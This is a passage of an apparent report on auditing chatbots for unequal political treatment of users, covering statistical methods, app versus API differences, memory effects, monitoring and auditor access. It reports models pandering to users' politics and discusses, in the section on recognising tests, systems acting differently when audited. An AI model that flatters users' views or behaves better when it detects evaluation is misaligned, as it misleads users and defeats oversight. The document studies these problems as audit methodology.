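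Bounds show how large the gap could be, given what the auditor can't see:

- **Worst-case bounds** assume nothing about the 40 missing answers. If all were 0, the conservatives' average would be 2.8, and if all were 10, it would be 6.8. The gap is therefore between −0.8 and 3.2.
- **Lee bounds**, named after the economist David Lee, assume that changing the user from conservative to liberal can only turn refusals into answers, never the reverse. Sixty liberal conversations would then have brought an answer either way, but the auditor doesn't know which ones. Removing the 40 highest liberal scores leaves an average of 4.67 and a gap of 0. Removing the 40 lowest leaves an average of 7.33 and a gap of 2.67.

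Both ranges include the true gap of zero. The Lee bounds are narrower, but their assumption can fail. For example, Li and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 refused liberals more often on some requests and conservatives more often on others, so the assumption would fail if an auditor pooled those requests.

In Timoneda's abortion test, the Lee bounds for the gap between strongly liberal and strongly conservative users were 7.8 to 8.4 points for DeepSeek, 3.3 to 4.6 for Grok and 1.2 to 2.2 for Mistral. These are fairly strong evidence of accommodation, though less so for Mistral, whose 95% interval came within 0.02 of zero. Claude's bounds were −0.4 to 4.6, so its gap could be zero.

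*Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?* (Wachter, Radloff and colleagues, 2025) fits one statistical model to whether an answer avoids the question and a second to the lean of the remaining answers. This stops refusals from counting as moderate views, but the second model still uses only the answers given, so its estimates also need bounds.

### A worked example: 19% against 27.2%

CrowdStrike gives no significance test or p-value for the difference between DeepSeek-R1's 19% rate of vulnerable code without trigger words and its 27.2% rate for an industrial control system based in Tibet. The calculation below is this report's own and assumes 250 independent programs in each group, from five attempts at each of 50 tasks. The 27.2% rate is consistent with that group size, because 27.2% of 250 is exactly 68.

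The standard error, a measure of how much the gap would vary by chance from one run of the test to another, is

√(0.19 × 0.81/250 + 0.272 × 0.728/250) ≈ 0.0375, or 3.75 percentage points.

Dividing the 8.2-point gap by 3.75 gives a z-score of about 2.2 and a p-value of about 0.03. If Tibet made no difference, a gap at least this large in either direction would appear about 3% of the time. The 95% interval for the gap runs from about 1 to 16 points.

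The Tibet result would pass the usual 5% threshold if CrowdStrike had chosen this comparison in advance. But it tested 121 contexts, which allows 120 comparisons with the baseline. Even if no context had any effect, we would expect three or four comparisons to have p-values this low. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of comparisons, giving 0.05/120, or about 0.0004. The Tibet result falls well short of meeting that threshold, which would have required a gap of about 14 points.

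Bonferroni is strict because it limits the chance of even one false alarm. The Benjamini–Hochberg method instead limits the expected share of false alarms among the reported findings. *evalci* (2026), a software package for comparing models, applies either this method or Holm's, a refinement of Bonferroni, to every comparison, including those a researcher might prefer not to report. Under Benjamini–Hochberg at the 5% level, the Tibet result would pass only if about 70 of the 120 comparisons had p-values roughly as low or lower. No one can check this unless CrowdStrike publishes all its results.

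#### Pairing by task

The calculation treats the 250 programs as unrelated, but five attempts at the same task are likely to resemble each other. Comparing the two conditions task by task accounts for this and removes differences in difficulty, since each task appears in both. Suppose half the variation between programs comes from differences in task difficulty. If mentioning Tibet increased the rate of vulnerable code equally on every task, pairing would reduce the standard error to about 2.7 points and the p-value to about 0.002. If the effect varied between tasks with a standard deviation of 20 points, the standard error would be 3.9 points and the p-value about 0.035. Neither p-value is below the Bonferroni threshold.

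Ignoring such groups, or clusters, can make results look much more certain than they are. On one reading test with several questions per passage, Miller found that the correct standard error was three times the naive one. Kaplan cites research finding that standard errors in typical evaluations of language models are 40–60% too small. In Timoneda's study, allowing for similar answers within a conversation changed p-values in both directions. The p-value for Grok's carry-over from abortion to guns rose from 0.001 to 0.022, while that for a small difference in DeepSeek's refusals on Catalonia fell from 0.069 to 0.006.

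#### Pooling contexts

CrowdStrike could also combine all the contexts that mention Tibet and compare them with the same contexts without it. Each political setting appeared in about 13 contexts on average, so this could provide about 3,250 programs per group. The standard error would fall to about 1 point if the programs were independent, but they come from the same 50 tasks. If Tibet's effect varies between tasks as in the second example above, the standard error would fall only to about 2.9 points, because extra contexts add no information about other tasks.

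An 8.2-point gap would then have a p-value of about 0.005. With only eight political settings to compare, the Bonferroni threshold would be about 0.006, so the result would narrowly pass. But the pooled gap might well be smaller if CrowdStrike published an especially striking example. A mixed-effects model could estimate the average effect of Tibet while allowing for differences between tasks and contexts. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) shows how such models relate to Miller's simpler formulas.

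### How many answers an audit needs

Before starting, an auditor should decide how small a difference the test needs to detect. Suppose vulnerable code rises from 20% to 25%, and the auditor wants an 80% chance of detecting this at the 5% level. The number of independent answers needed in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.20 × 0.80 + 0.25 × 0.75)/0.05² ≈ 1,090.

With 250 answers per group, the chance of detecting the rise is only about 27%. A Bonferroni correction for 120 comparisons would increase the number of answers needed to about 2,650 per group. Pairing answers by task could reduce the number needed, while similar answers within a task could increase it.

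### Showing that treatment is equal

A result that is not statistically significant doesn't show that a model treats people equally. Suppose a model writes 250 programs for Democrats, of which 20% are vulnerable, and 250 for Republicans, of which 21% are vulnerable. The p-value is 0.78, but the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 6 points better for Republicans to 8 points worse. The test was too small to rule out a gap that would matter to users.

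An equivalence test assumes there is a meaningful difference between the parties unless the data rule it out. The auditor first states a margin, m, the largest difference that would count as negligible. Deciding who should set this margin is a matter of fairness rather than statistics. The test then has to reject two possibilities, that the true difference is m or more in one party's favour and that it is m or more in the other's. At the 5% level, this means checking whether the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference lies between −m and +m.

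With a margin of 5 points, the example above fails because its 90% interval, from −4.9 to +6.9, extends beyond +5. With the same observed rates but 2,000 programs per group, the interval would run from about −1.1 to +3.1, and the auditor could conclude that any difference was smaller than the margin. If both true rates are 20%, the auditor needs about 1,100 programs per group for an 80% chance of passing with a 5-point margin, and about 3,050 with a 3-point margin.

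A stated margin also keeps auditors from reporting trivial differences as findings. In Timoneda's study, GPT-5.5's answers on climate change shifted with the user's views by a statistically significant amount (p < 0.001), but the averages were 9.98 for strong sceptics and 10.00 for strong believers in the science.

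## Testing the product people use

Most of the audits described so far sent their questions through an API, but most people use chatbots through a website or app, where other software also handles the question and the answer. Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) note in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* that apps put a hidden system prompt, which an ordinary API request lacks, in front of the user's message. The app may also search the web, and a filter may block the question or the answer. OpenAI's router moves some sensitive ChatGPT conversations to a different model.

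The app also has information about who is asking. Metaxa and Engler (2026), in *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information*, see a turning point in 2024, when OpenAI gave ChatGPT a memory that carries details from one conversation to the next. Anthropic, Google, xAI and others followed. Even with memory switched off, models can often still access the user's full name, general location and data about how they use the app, according to *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), by Princeton's Algorithms+Elections Project.

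For an audit of politically conditioned behaviour, these layers matter where they affect users differently. Let L(u) be the amount by which the app's extra software changes the average score of answers to user u. Then

gap in the app = gap through the API + L(Democrat) − L(Republican).

If a system prompt shifts everyone's answers by the same amount, it doesn't affect a comparison between users with different politics. But the comparison is affected by a filter that reacts to the word "murder" in an argument against abortion, or by a memory that contains one user's views on guns.

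### How far app and API answers differ

Wang and colleagues sent identical prompts to seven versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini through both the app and the API, within seconds of each other. They used nine sets of test questions on general ability, social bias, sycophancy and factual knowledge. On average, the API's answers were 3.4 percentage points more accurate than the app's. For ChatGPT, the gap was about as large as that between GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4 through the API.

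Auditors sometimes try to imitate an app by adding a leaked system prompt to their API requests. Wang and colleagues tried this and also varied the settings for randomness and reasoning, but neither reliably made the API match the app. Companies don't reveal exactly which model version an app uses, so part of the difference may come from slightly different models. The researchers also switched off memory and, where possible, web search, so the app may differ more from the API in everyday use.

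Answers were also less consistent in the app, where two runs of the same question agreed 2.1 percentage points less often than through the API. An auditor who uses API results to decide how many answers to collect from an app may therefore collect too few.

Whether a model will behave worse in the app or through the API is hard to predict. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) reports on 56 conversations of 20 turns each, in which a language model played a user with delusional or conspiratorial ideas. Half the conversations used the ChatGPT app, and half used the API versions that OpenAI provides for studying the app's models. With ChatGPT-4o, the API produced nearly twice as much flattery, escalation and other harmful behaviour as the app, and the app referred users to outside help 40 times as often. With ChatGPT-5, the app behaved somewhat worse than the API.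 Each combination of model and access route had only 14 conversations, and the human graders agreed only moderately (a correlation of 0.52), so the reversal is more informative than the exact size of the differences.

Other comparisons also point in different directions. *Dual Standards* (2026) found that the web versions of ChatGPT and Gemini moderated sensitive statements more strictly than their APIs did, intervening in 18% of responses. *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?* (2026) gave seven models psychological questionnaires and found lower hostility through the API than through the apps. An auditor therefore can't apply a standard correction to API results.

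The text to score can also differ between the chat product and the API. *Challenges of Auditing* (2026), a study of health questions, found that every GPT-5.4 answer in ChatGPT began with a short preamble about the model's approach, while the API's answers had none. If a chatbot opened a political answer by promising to be balanced, the auditor would have to decide whether to show the judge that sentence.

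None of these five studies compared users with different politics. They show that the app's layers change answers, but not whether the changes differ between Democrats and Republicans.

### Princeton's field audit

The Algorithms+Elections Project tested this in users' own accounts. Between October 31 and November 3, 2026, just before the midterm elections, it recruited 160 ChatGPT users in Texas, Ohio, Michigan, Iowa and Maine, which all had competitive Senate races. Participants first told the researchers their party, ideology and voting intentions. The researchers never passed these answers to ChatGPT, so its only information about a participant's politics was what it already had.

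Participants installed a browser extension that sent questions through their accounts and recorded the replies. The questions covered candidates' positions, the current administration, local election news and voting advice. One was which Texas Senate candidate to choose if the voter's main concern was the cost of living. The extension sent each question four times, twice with memory on and twice with it off.

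Two model judges, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1, rated the answers from −3 (favours the Democratic side) to +3 (favours the Republican side). Each judge received all four answers to a question together, in random order and without labels showing which had used memory. The researchers then took the average difference in slant between answers with and without memory, and subtracted the average difference between two answers under the same setting to remove the variation that comes from repeating a question.

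| Outcome | Result |
|---|---|
| Extra difference in slant when memory is on, in either direction | 0.12 standard deviations (p < 0.001) |
| Movement towards the user's own party | 0.10 standard deviations (p < 0.05) |
| Outright voting recommendations | 2 of 576 voting-advice answers |

The first result is about 0.1 points on the seven-point scale, so the movement towards the user's party is slightly smaller than that. If Democrats' and Republicans' answers moved equally far, memory pushed the two groups about 0.2 standard deviations apart, or less than 0.2 points. The evidence that answers moved towards the user's party is also weaker than the evidence that they moved at all. If the p-value was just below 0.05, the 95% interval for movement towards the user's party would run from almost zero to about 0.2 standard deviations.

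Both outright recommendations came with memory on, but two cases are too few to show that memory caused them. If half of the 576 answers used memory, both would fall in that half by chance about a quarter of the time.

An average this small could mean that memory shifts everybody's answers slightly, or that it leaves nine users in ten unaffected and moves the tenth user's answers by a full standard deviation. In one example the project gives of a large change, a Michigan Democrat who cared most about protecting democracy got an answer rated 0 with memory off, and one rated −3 with memory on that recommended the Democratic candidate. An Ohio Republican's answer moved from −1.5 to 0. Single answers also vary by chance, so these examples can't show how the effect is spread across users, but results broken down by user could.

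The effect looks tiny next to the shifts that Törnberg and Schimmel produced with party labels. The two studies used different models, questions and scales, so their numbers aren't directly comparable. Still, the contrast fits the finding of Weeber and colleagues that explicit cues have larger effects than subtle ones. The field audit measured only what memory adds. ChatGPT could still respond to a name or a location with memory off, and both sets of answers would then include that effect. The audit also can't separate the effect of a user's politics from that of other details in memory. A Democrat's saved chats may mention a union job, and an answer that emphasises labour law for that reason would count as movement towards the user's party.

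The project describes a subtle slant in what answers emphasise, with no substantial differences in sources or tone. Tameez (2026), in Nieman Lab, quotes the project's finding that answers with memory were 3% shorter and cited government websites slightly less often.

All these numbers are preliminary. The project warned that they may change as it refines its methods and data, and Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (2026) kept the warning when it republished the post on November 18.

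The researchers also had to protect private information, because a personalised answer can reveal someone's job, health or family. Participants read every answer before sharing it and could hide any part. Software then removed any remaining sensitive details. This is a sensible way to get meaningful consent, but it makes the analysis harder. People may be more likely to hide parts of personalised answers, and those parts would show how memory shaped the answers.

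### Volunteers, test accounts and donated logs

Volunteers' accounts give an auditor access to memories built up through real use. But recruiting volunteers is slow, the work needs ethical review and privacy protection, and each account can be used for only a limited number of questions. The auditor also cannot randomly assign volunteers' politics, and people willing to install a browser extension may not be typical users. Because ChatGPT's memory draws on earlier conversations, a test question about whom to vote for could affect the answers it later gives the volunteer, both during the audit and after it.

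An auditor who creates accounts for testing controls their chat history. The auditor can hold the same conversations on two new accounts, except for the political ones, which gives a proper paired comparison. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* used this approach on a very small scale. However, an invented history of a few chats may not resemble a real person's, and some companies' terms restrict such accounts.

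Using test accounts also takes a lot of work. Kirgis and colleagues had research assistants copy messages into ChatGPT by hand. Wang and colleagues automated the process with eleven paid accounts, but limited themselves to 150 questions every three hours, partly to avoid triggering bot detection. They cut six standard tests from 28,659 questions to 858 to make the work manageable, and still needed eleven weeks.

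Auditors can use donated conversation logs to study what people ask without sending new queries. The logs can also preserve answers from models that no longer exist. But they rarely contain a paired comparison, as the WildChat analysis by Bisbee and colleagues illustrates, and they seldom show the system prompt or what the product had stored in memory about the user. Donors may leave out embarrassing conversations, and the ones they share can contain private information about other people. Metaxa and Engler describe existing efforts to save conversations as isolated and limited in time.

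The three methods work well together. Auditors can draw realistic questions from logs, use test accounts to establish whether a political history changes the answers, and use volunteers to measure how large the change is for real users.

### How long a finding lasts

An audit's results may soon be out of date, whichever method the auditor uses. Kirgis and colleagues compared their October 2025 results for the ChatGPT-5 API with those of an August test of the same endpoint, the address to which software sends requests. In August, harmful behaviour was about ten times as common as helpful behaviour, such as pushing back. By October, helpful behaviour was far more common. ChatGPT-4o's results were similar in both rounds, so a difference in testing procedure is less likely to explain the reversal.

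Metaxa and Engler argue that one-off audits can't keep up with models that change without notice. Once a model has changed, nobody can go back and ask the old version new questions. They want researchers to send the same questions every day or week and keep all the answers. They also argue, from experience with social media, that researchers can't rely on companies to supply the data.

Their example is AI Watchman, which Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025) describe in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*. Every two weeks, it asks models to repeat 3,121 Wikipedia pages on 421 social and political topics, and counts refusals. In September 2025, these ranged from 1.2% for GPT-5 to 3.9% for GPT-4.1. Two changes stood out:

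- Between August 18 and September 1, GPT-4.1's refusals on the topic of Israel's global image rose from about 20% to 60%. GPT-5's did not increase.
- On September 2, GPT-5's refusals on abortion rose from 0% to 20%, while Texas was debating a bill on abortion medication. GPT-4.1's reached 30% about a week later.

The percentages make these changes look bigger than they were. GPT-5's jump on abortion came from two pages, and the Israel topic had at most ten. Dai and colleagues therefore repeated some of the abortion requests 100 times with GPT-4.1. It refused "History of abortion" every time and never refused an unrelated page on skilled workers. It also explicitly refused "Anti-abortion movements" 75 times, although it had not refused that page in the regular monitoring. A single request every two weeks can easily miss refusals even at that rate. The repeats are good evidence that GPT-4.1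 was refusing abortion pages in September, but without 100 repeats from August, the size of the increase is uncertain. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that the link to events in Texas is speculation.

AI Watchman estimates what ChatGPT users would see by combining GPT's API answers with OpenAI's separate content filter, but the results of Wang and colleagues cast doubt on this approach. It also sends no identity cues, so it can detect a new refusal policy but not unequal treatment of users.

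*Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election Season* (Cen, Ilyas and colleagues, 2025), the largest monitoring study, did include such cues. The researchers wrote 573 questions and phrased each in 22 ways, some beginning with statements such as "I am a Democrat". They put the resulting 12,606 prompts to 12 models almost daily from July 23 to November 12, 2024. Every model's answers varied somewhat with the personal details, and those of Gemini models varied most.

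To separate changes in the models from changes in the news, Cen and colleagues asked some questions about current developments and others whose answers campaign events should not affect, such as how the election process works. Eight of the models also had no internet access, so a lasting change in their answers had to come from the model or the software around it.

Cen and colleagues found sudden, lasting changes on September 3, September 24 and October 2. The October 2 change occurred because OpenAI replaced one GPT-4o version with another. The September 3 change affected several Claude and GPT models at once and has no clear explanation. Anthropic and OpenAI could both have changed their models that day, but the study also began using a different version of Perplexity's model then, so a change in the researchers' own software is another possibility to rule out. The examples they give show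 mild changes. After September 3, for instance, Claude 3.5 Sonnet began an answer about vote shares with an apology, then declined to make a prediction much as before.

The study cost $33,482, or about $300 a day, plus $11,300 in research credits from OpenAI and Google. It left out chat apps because of their usage limits and because the researchers would have needed new accounts every day to keep earlier questions from influencing later answers. At Wang and colleagues' pace, one round of the study's questions would take more than ten days.

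More recent monitoring has still not combined scale with realism. Abazorius (2026), in *Q&A*, describes MIT's LLM Election Observatory, which repeated the same questions every few days before the 2026 midterms while varying the user's location and party. Princeton's team cites the observatory as an example of an audit that does not reflect how people use chatbots.

### Testing whether an API still serves the same model

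An auditor who finds a new gap between Democrats and Republicans will want to know whether the model changed or the first result was a fluke. The model's name doesn't settle this, since a company can change the model and keep the name. *Model Equality Testing* by Gao, Liang and Guestrin, which Kirgis and colleagues cite, treats the problem as a standard statistical question of whether two samples come from the same distribution.

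One way to test this is to adapt the measure of excess difference, with dates in place of parties. If A and B are answers to the same prompts on two dates, A′ and B′ are second runs on those dates, and d is the average difference between two sets of answers, then

T = d(A, B) − ½[d(A, A′) + d(B, B′)].

T should be close to zero if nothing has changed. To find out how large it could get by chance, the auditor pools the answers to each prompt, randomly reassigns their dates and recalculates T, then repeats this thousands of times. The p-value is the share of these shuffles in which T is at least as large as the real figure. Suppose a model refuses a question 10 times out of 50 in January and 22 times out of 50 in March. Random shuffling would produce a difference at least this large only about 2% of the time.

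A test for changes between two dates has to use the same settings on both. It also needs several runs, even at zero temperature, because Cen and colleagues found that answers still varied at that setting. The auditor needs saved answers from the first date, as Timoneda had when comparing two releases of Grok. If the developer has published the model's weights, the auditor can instead compare the API's answers with those from a copy run on another computer.

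Adding non-political prompts helps narrow down why political answers have changed. Cen and colleagues included mathematics and medical questions for this purpose. If those answers change too, the company may have replaced the whole model. A new filter or instruction is more likely if only the political answers change.

A statistically significant result may reflect a trivial change, such as the model starting to apologise more often. The test can also miss a real change if the company gives the new version to only some users. If one request in ten goes to the new model, the average difference shrinks to a tenth of its full size, and the auditor needs roughly 100 times as many answers to detect it.

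### If the system recognises the test

A system may respond differently to an auditor than to other users, although everything so far assumes that it doesn't. The models in Törnberg and Schimmel's study usually guessed that a researcher or pollster was asking, and *The Audit Decides the Verdict* found much larger disparities when the test was disguised.

Suppose a chatbot's answers to liberals and conservatives really differ by 6 points, but it detects that half of the auditor's conversations are tests and treats both sides equally in those. The auditor will measure a gap of 3 points. If the chatbot detects every test, the auditor will measure no gap. Collecting more answers doesn't fix this, because it only gives a more precise estimate of how the chatbot behaves when tested. An audit that finds equal treatment is therefore more vulnerable to this problem than one that finds a gap. But detecting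 a test could also exaggerate a gap, for instance if a model treats a party label in a questionnaire as an instruction to play a partisan.

The auditor can measure how much a survey-like format affects the results by sending the same request and identity cue twice, once worded like a survey and once like an ordinary message. If the gap between parties differs, the survey result is a poor guide to what users get. Using real messages from donated logs helps, as does sending them through volunteers' accounts, although the same curated question arriving four times may still look unusual.

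Even if testers disguise their questions, a company's software could identify them from their account, their browser or the speed of their requests, and send those requests to a different model. Wang and colleagues used a fresh browser for every question and sent all the questions from the same network, but they could not rule out hidden differences in routing.

A long-running monitor's questions become familiar, so a developer could train a model to handle them well without changing how it treats similar requests. AI Watchman, for example, publishes its prompts, and all those it sends to chat models begin with "repeat after me" or the Chinese equivalent. Monitors can guard against such training by keeping some questions secret and checking whether results improve faster on the public ones than on the secret ones.

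## What access outside auditors get and on what terms

OpenAI can check which saved memories, instructions and filters affected the chatbot's answer to a volunteer in Princeton's field audit. Princeton's researchers could only switch memory on and off and compare the results. Most outside auditors face the same limit, so they can often show that a chatbot treats two people differently but not why.

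### What each level of access can establish

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) divides access into levels. White-box access adds to black-box access by giving an auditor the model's weights and activations and the ability to fine-tune it (train it further). "Outside-the-box" access covers material about the model and its context, such as documentation, training data, deployment details and the developer's own test results. Auditors can use these materials to answer different questions about politically conditioned behaviour.

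| Material | What an auditor can establish | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Answers from an app or API | Whether treatment differs with the user's politics | Which part of the system causes the difference |
| System prompts, filters and logs | Whether a product layer causes it | How the model came to behave as it does, if no layer is responsible |
| Weights and activations | Whether the model represents the user's politics and uses that information | How training produced the behaviour |
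| Training data, instructions to raters and internal guidelines | Whether the developer asked for the behaviour or knew about it | Intentions that nobody wrote down |

Logs matter most when a chatbot refuses to answer. Suppose an app refuses 28% of conservatives' questions about abortion and 10% of liberals'. If f(u) is the share of user u's messages that a filter blocks, and m(u) is the share of the remaining messages that the model refuses, the total refusal rate is

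r(u) = f(u) + (1 − f(u)) × m(u).

The 28% could mean that the filter blocks nothing and the model refuses conservatives far more often than liberals. It could also mean that the filter blocks 20% of conservatives' messages and the model refuses 10% of the rest, the same rate as for liberals. The developer would need to retrain the model in the first case but only fix the filter in the second. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reports that researchers who test closed systems often cannot tell whether a filter, the model or the user interface stopped an answer. A log that records which component refused each message would show which explanation is correct. Because the messages that get past a filter may be milder than the ones it blocks, the auditor should also send the blocked ones straight to the model.

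Casper and colleagues use political sycophancy to explain what white-box access adds. With black-box access, an auditor can only collect examples of a model not pandering to conservatives or liberals. With white-box access, the auditor can also train a classifier on the model's internal representations to detect whether the user has revealed conservative or liberal views. If the classifier fails, that is stronger evidence that the model will not treat the two groups differently.

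But few capable models would pass this test. When a user writes "I'm a conservative", the model has to process those words, and a good classifier will almost always find a trace of them. A model can also represent that information without using it. The auditor therefore also needs to suppress the representation, as *The Amplifying Mirror* did in a small Llama model, and see whether the gap between the answers shrinks. The classifier is more useful on its own for indirect hints, such as a mention of a church or a truck, where the auditor doesn't know whether the model has inferred the user's politics.

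Auditors need documents to determine whether a developer intended a model's behaviour. Timoneda could not tell whether xAI meant to change how Grok treated liberals and conservatives, but a record of xAI's instructions to its trainers might show whether it did. Casper and colleagues note that training details can help trace a problem to a deliberate choice, and that internal test results show how a developer responded to problems it had found. Asking the model to explain itself is a poor substitute because models' explanations often do not match how they reached an answer.

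Metaxa and Engler draw a stronger conclusion without such documents. They write that models' political outputs are "neither accidental nor unconnected from the normative perspectives of their developers", and point out that companies publish political goals for their models and choose the training data and system prompts. This is good evidence that developers influence a model's overall political lean, but much weaker evidence that anyone wanted Democrats and Republicans to get different answers. Those differences could easily be a side effect of training on human preferences.

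### How much access an audit needs

Casper and colleagues also argue that black-box results depend heavily on which inputs the auditor thinks of trying. Auditors cannot test every possible input, and a developer who knows the test can fix the model's answers to it without fixing the underlying problem. The argument can be judged on its merits, though three members of the team worked at Apollo Research, a company that tests AI models and has since argued for deeper access for evaluators like itself.

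*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit and is more positive about what it can achieve. Such access works on models of any design, carries fewer risks than deeper access, and produces evidence about the system's actual behaviour. The paper goes too far in guaranteeing that the results match how a system behaves in practice, because Wang and colleagues found differences between apps and APIs, although querying an app directly does show how that app behaves.

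Unfair political treatment consists of differences between a model's answers, so an auditor can prove it with black-box access alone. Access to the model's internals matters more when someone has to decide what to fix, or when an audit finds no difference, because the auditor may not have tried the words that would have produced one.

Developers give several reasons for limiting inside access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that some information about its safety work could help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing and training, is commercially sensitive. Stolen weights would let someone else run the model without its safeguards. Google told the European Union in 2021 that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to source code, such as testing its inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call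 this claim unsubstantiated.

Casper and colleagues suggest several ways to reduce the risk of leaks:

- A company could let auditors run their analyses on its servers through a special API, without copying the weights. Some requests would still need review, because certain combinations of internal numbers could allow an auditor to reconstruct the weights.
- Auditors could develop their tests on a mock model and have the company run them on the real one.
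- Auditors could work in a secure room on the company's premises, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency's more than 300 inspectors visit nuclear sites.
- Contracts and professional rules could punish leaks, as they do in financial auditing.

With these protections, they argue, auditors need not pose more risk than employees, whom rival companies regularly recruit.

User privacy is a stronger objection when an auditor asks for logs. People's conversations with a chatbot can reveal how they vote, and few of them have agreed to let an outsider read them. But an auditor could ask only for logs from its own test accounts. These would show the full system prompt, any memories the app inserted and which component produced a refusal, without exposing anyone else's conversations. They would probably be enough to trace most differences that arise in the product's layers, even if the auditor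 had no access to the weights.

### Auditors whom nobody invited

AI companies have more control over researchers than search engines or social networks have. Leading AI models usually require an account, and other people cannot see the answers, whereas anyone can search the web without an account or read public posts on social media. Longpre and colleagues found that leading companies' terms of service prohibited independent research into most sensitive flaws in their models. Companies had suspended researchers' accounts without warning, explanation or a chance to appeal. A suspension also disrupts a researcher's other work, so fear of suspension can discourage people from starting a project or publishing the results.

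These rules mainly target people who try to get forbidden content from a model, such as instructions for making weapons. Most questions in a political audit are ones any voter might ask. The risk comes more from how the auditor asks them, such as by creating accounts for invented people or automating a consumer app. Some studies also request forbidden content, as Li and colleagues did when comparing refusals.

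Even without a suspension, usage limits and cost restrict what an auditor can do, as Wang and colleagues found when they tested apps. An app may therefore change before an uninvited team can finish a large audit of it.

The legal position is also unclear. Longpre and colleagues cite US Department of Justice guidelines under which prosecutors should not charge good-faith security researchers. The guidelines define such research as work on security flaws, which does not clearly include testing whether a model answers Republicans and Democrats differently. They also cover only criminal charges, so a company could still sue a researcher for breaking its terms or close the researcher's account.

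Longpre and colleagues propose that companies offer two kinds of safe harbour, meaning a promise not to punish researchers who follow agreed rules. A legal safe harbour would protect good-faith research from lawsuits, including research on any unwanted behaviour that a company's usage policy covers. A technical safe harbour would protect researchers' accounts from suspension. Because people who want to misuse a model could pretend to be researchers, companies could let universities or nonprofits decide who qualifies, or at least give suspended researchers a transparent way to appeal.

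Some companies ran researcher access programmes in 2024, but Longpre and colleagues consider them inadequate. The companies choose who gets in, applicants who know staff seem to have an advantage, and applicants may never hear back. A company can also favour researchers who share its values, which is a particular concern when the subject is politics.

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025) builds on the safe-harbour proposal. It calls for standard reports of flaws in AI systems, company programmes that accept these reports and protect the people who submit them, and a way to share reports with other developers whose models may have the same flaw. Sharing reports would suit political audits, since studies often find the same pattern in models from several developers.

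Security researchers commonly tell a company about a flaw in private and give it time to respond before they publish, because attackers could otherwise exploit the flaw. This practice fits political audits less well, since a gap between answers to Democrats and Republicans gives attackers much less to exploit. Advance notice also lets the company train its model on the reported questions, which Casper and colleagues warn may leave the underlying problem in place. A short notice period is still useful because the company may spot a mistake in the audit. Before giving notice, the auditor should save every answer and keep some questions secret for a later retest.

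### The evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI invited

Anthropic and OpenAI announced much deeper access for selected outsiders in late 2026, after both signed a White House accord that includes a pledge to use external evaluators. On October 15, Anthropic said it was giving "employee-like access" to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. It is also working with SecureBio and Accenture.

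*Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news report, quotes the terms of METR's access to Anthropic. Six METR researchers have Anthropic laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with them as they would with colleagues. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and information about model architectures. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

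OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on November 16 and covers four organisations. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes Apollo Research's part, and *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms for Transluce, a nonprofit research lab. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes OpenAI's plans for all four in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

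| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Whether models covertly work against their developers | How well OpenAI's internal tests capture deception, manipulation and cheating on tasks |
| Team or length | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December |
| What the company can redact | Narrow categories set in advance | Confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
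| Limits on publication | No company veto | Information from staff needs OpenAI's confirmation or independent proof | No results about models that only OpenAI uses |

The other two agreements differ from these. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and can set its own priorities within that task. Goodfire, a company that studies models' internals, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers but will also publish some findings. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's agreement looks like contract work.

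OpenAI's arrangements fall short of the "employee-like access" that its chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised in September. Transluce says its own access is not comparable to that. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the safety researcher Sydney Von Arx objects that only two of the four groups seem to have permission to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. If an employee OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards exist yet for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

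The rule about confirming what employees say would seriously hinder an investigation of political intent. If an employee told an evaluator that managers had asked for firmer answers to conservatives, Apollo's terms would bar the evaluator from publishing that unless OpenAI confirmed it or the evaluator established it independently. If OpenAI declined to confirm something, Apollo could say so and explain how this limited its conclusions. Readers would then know that something was missing, but probably not what.

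The right to describe redactions has already proved useful. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. For that report, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, a much broader right than the one it announced in October. METR's staff had started the work in August, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic said it removed the evidence because it could help other developers advance faster. That would be a weak reason to hide refusal rates for Democrats and Republicans, since a competitor could learn little from them about how to build a better model.

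Delaying publication of a political audit could do more damage than redacting it. OpenAI can ask its assessors to postpone publication. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that the company's principles for outside assessors include time to fix findings before they are published. If an audit finds slanted voting advice in October, a delay of a few weeks would keep the result from voters until after a November election.

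### Political treatment of users is outside the announced scopes

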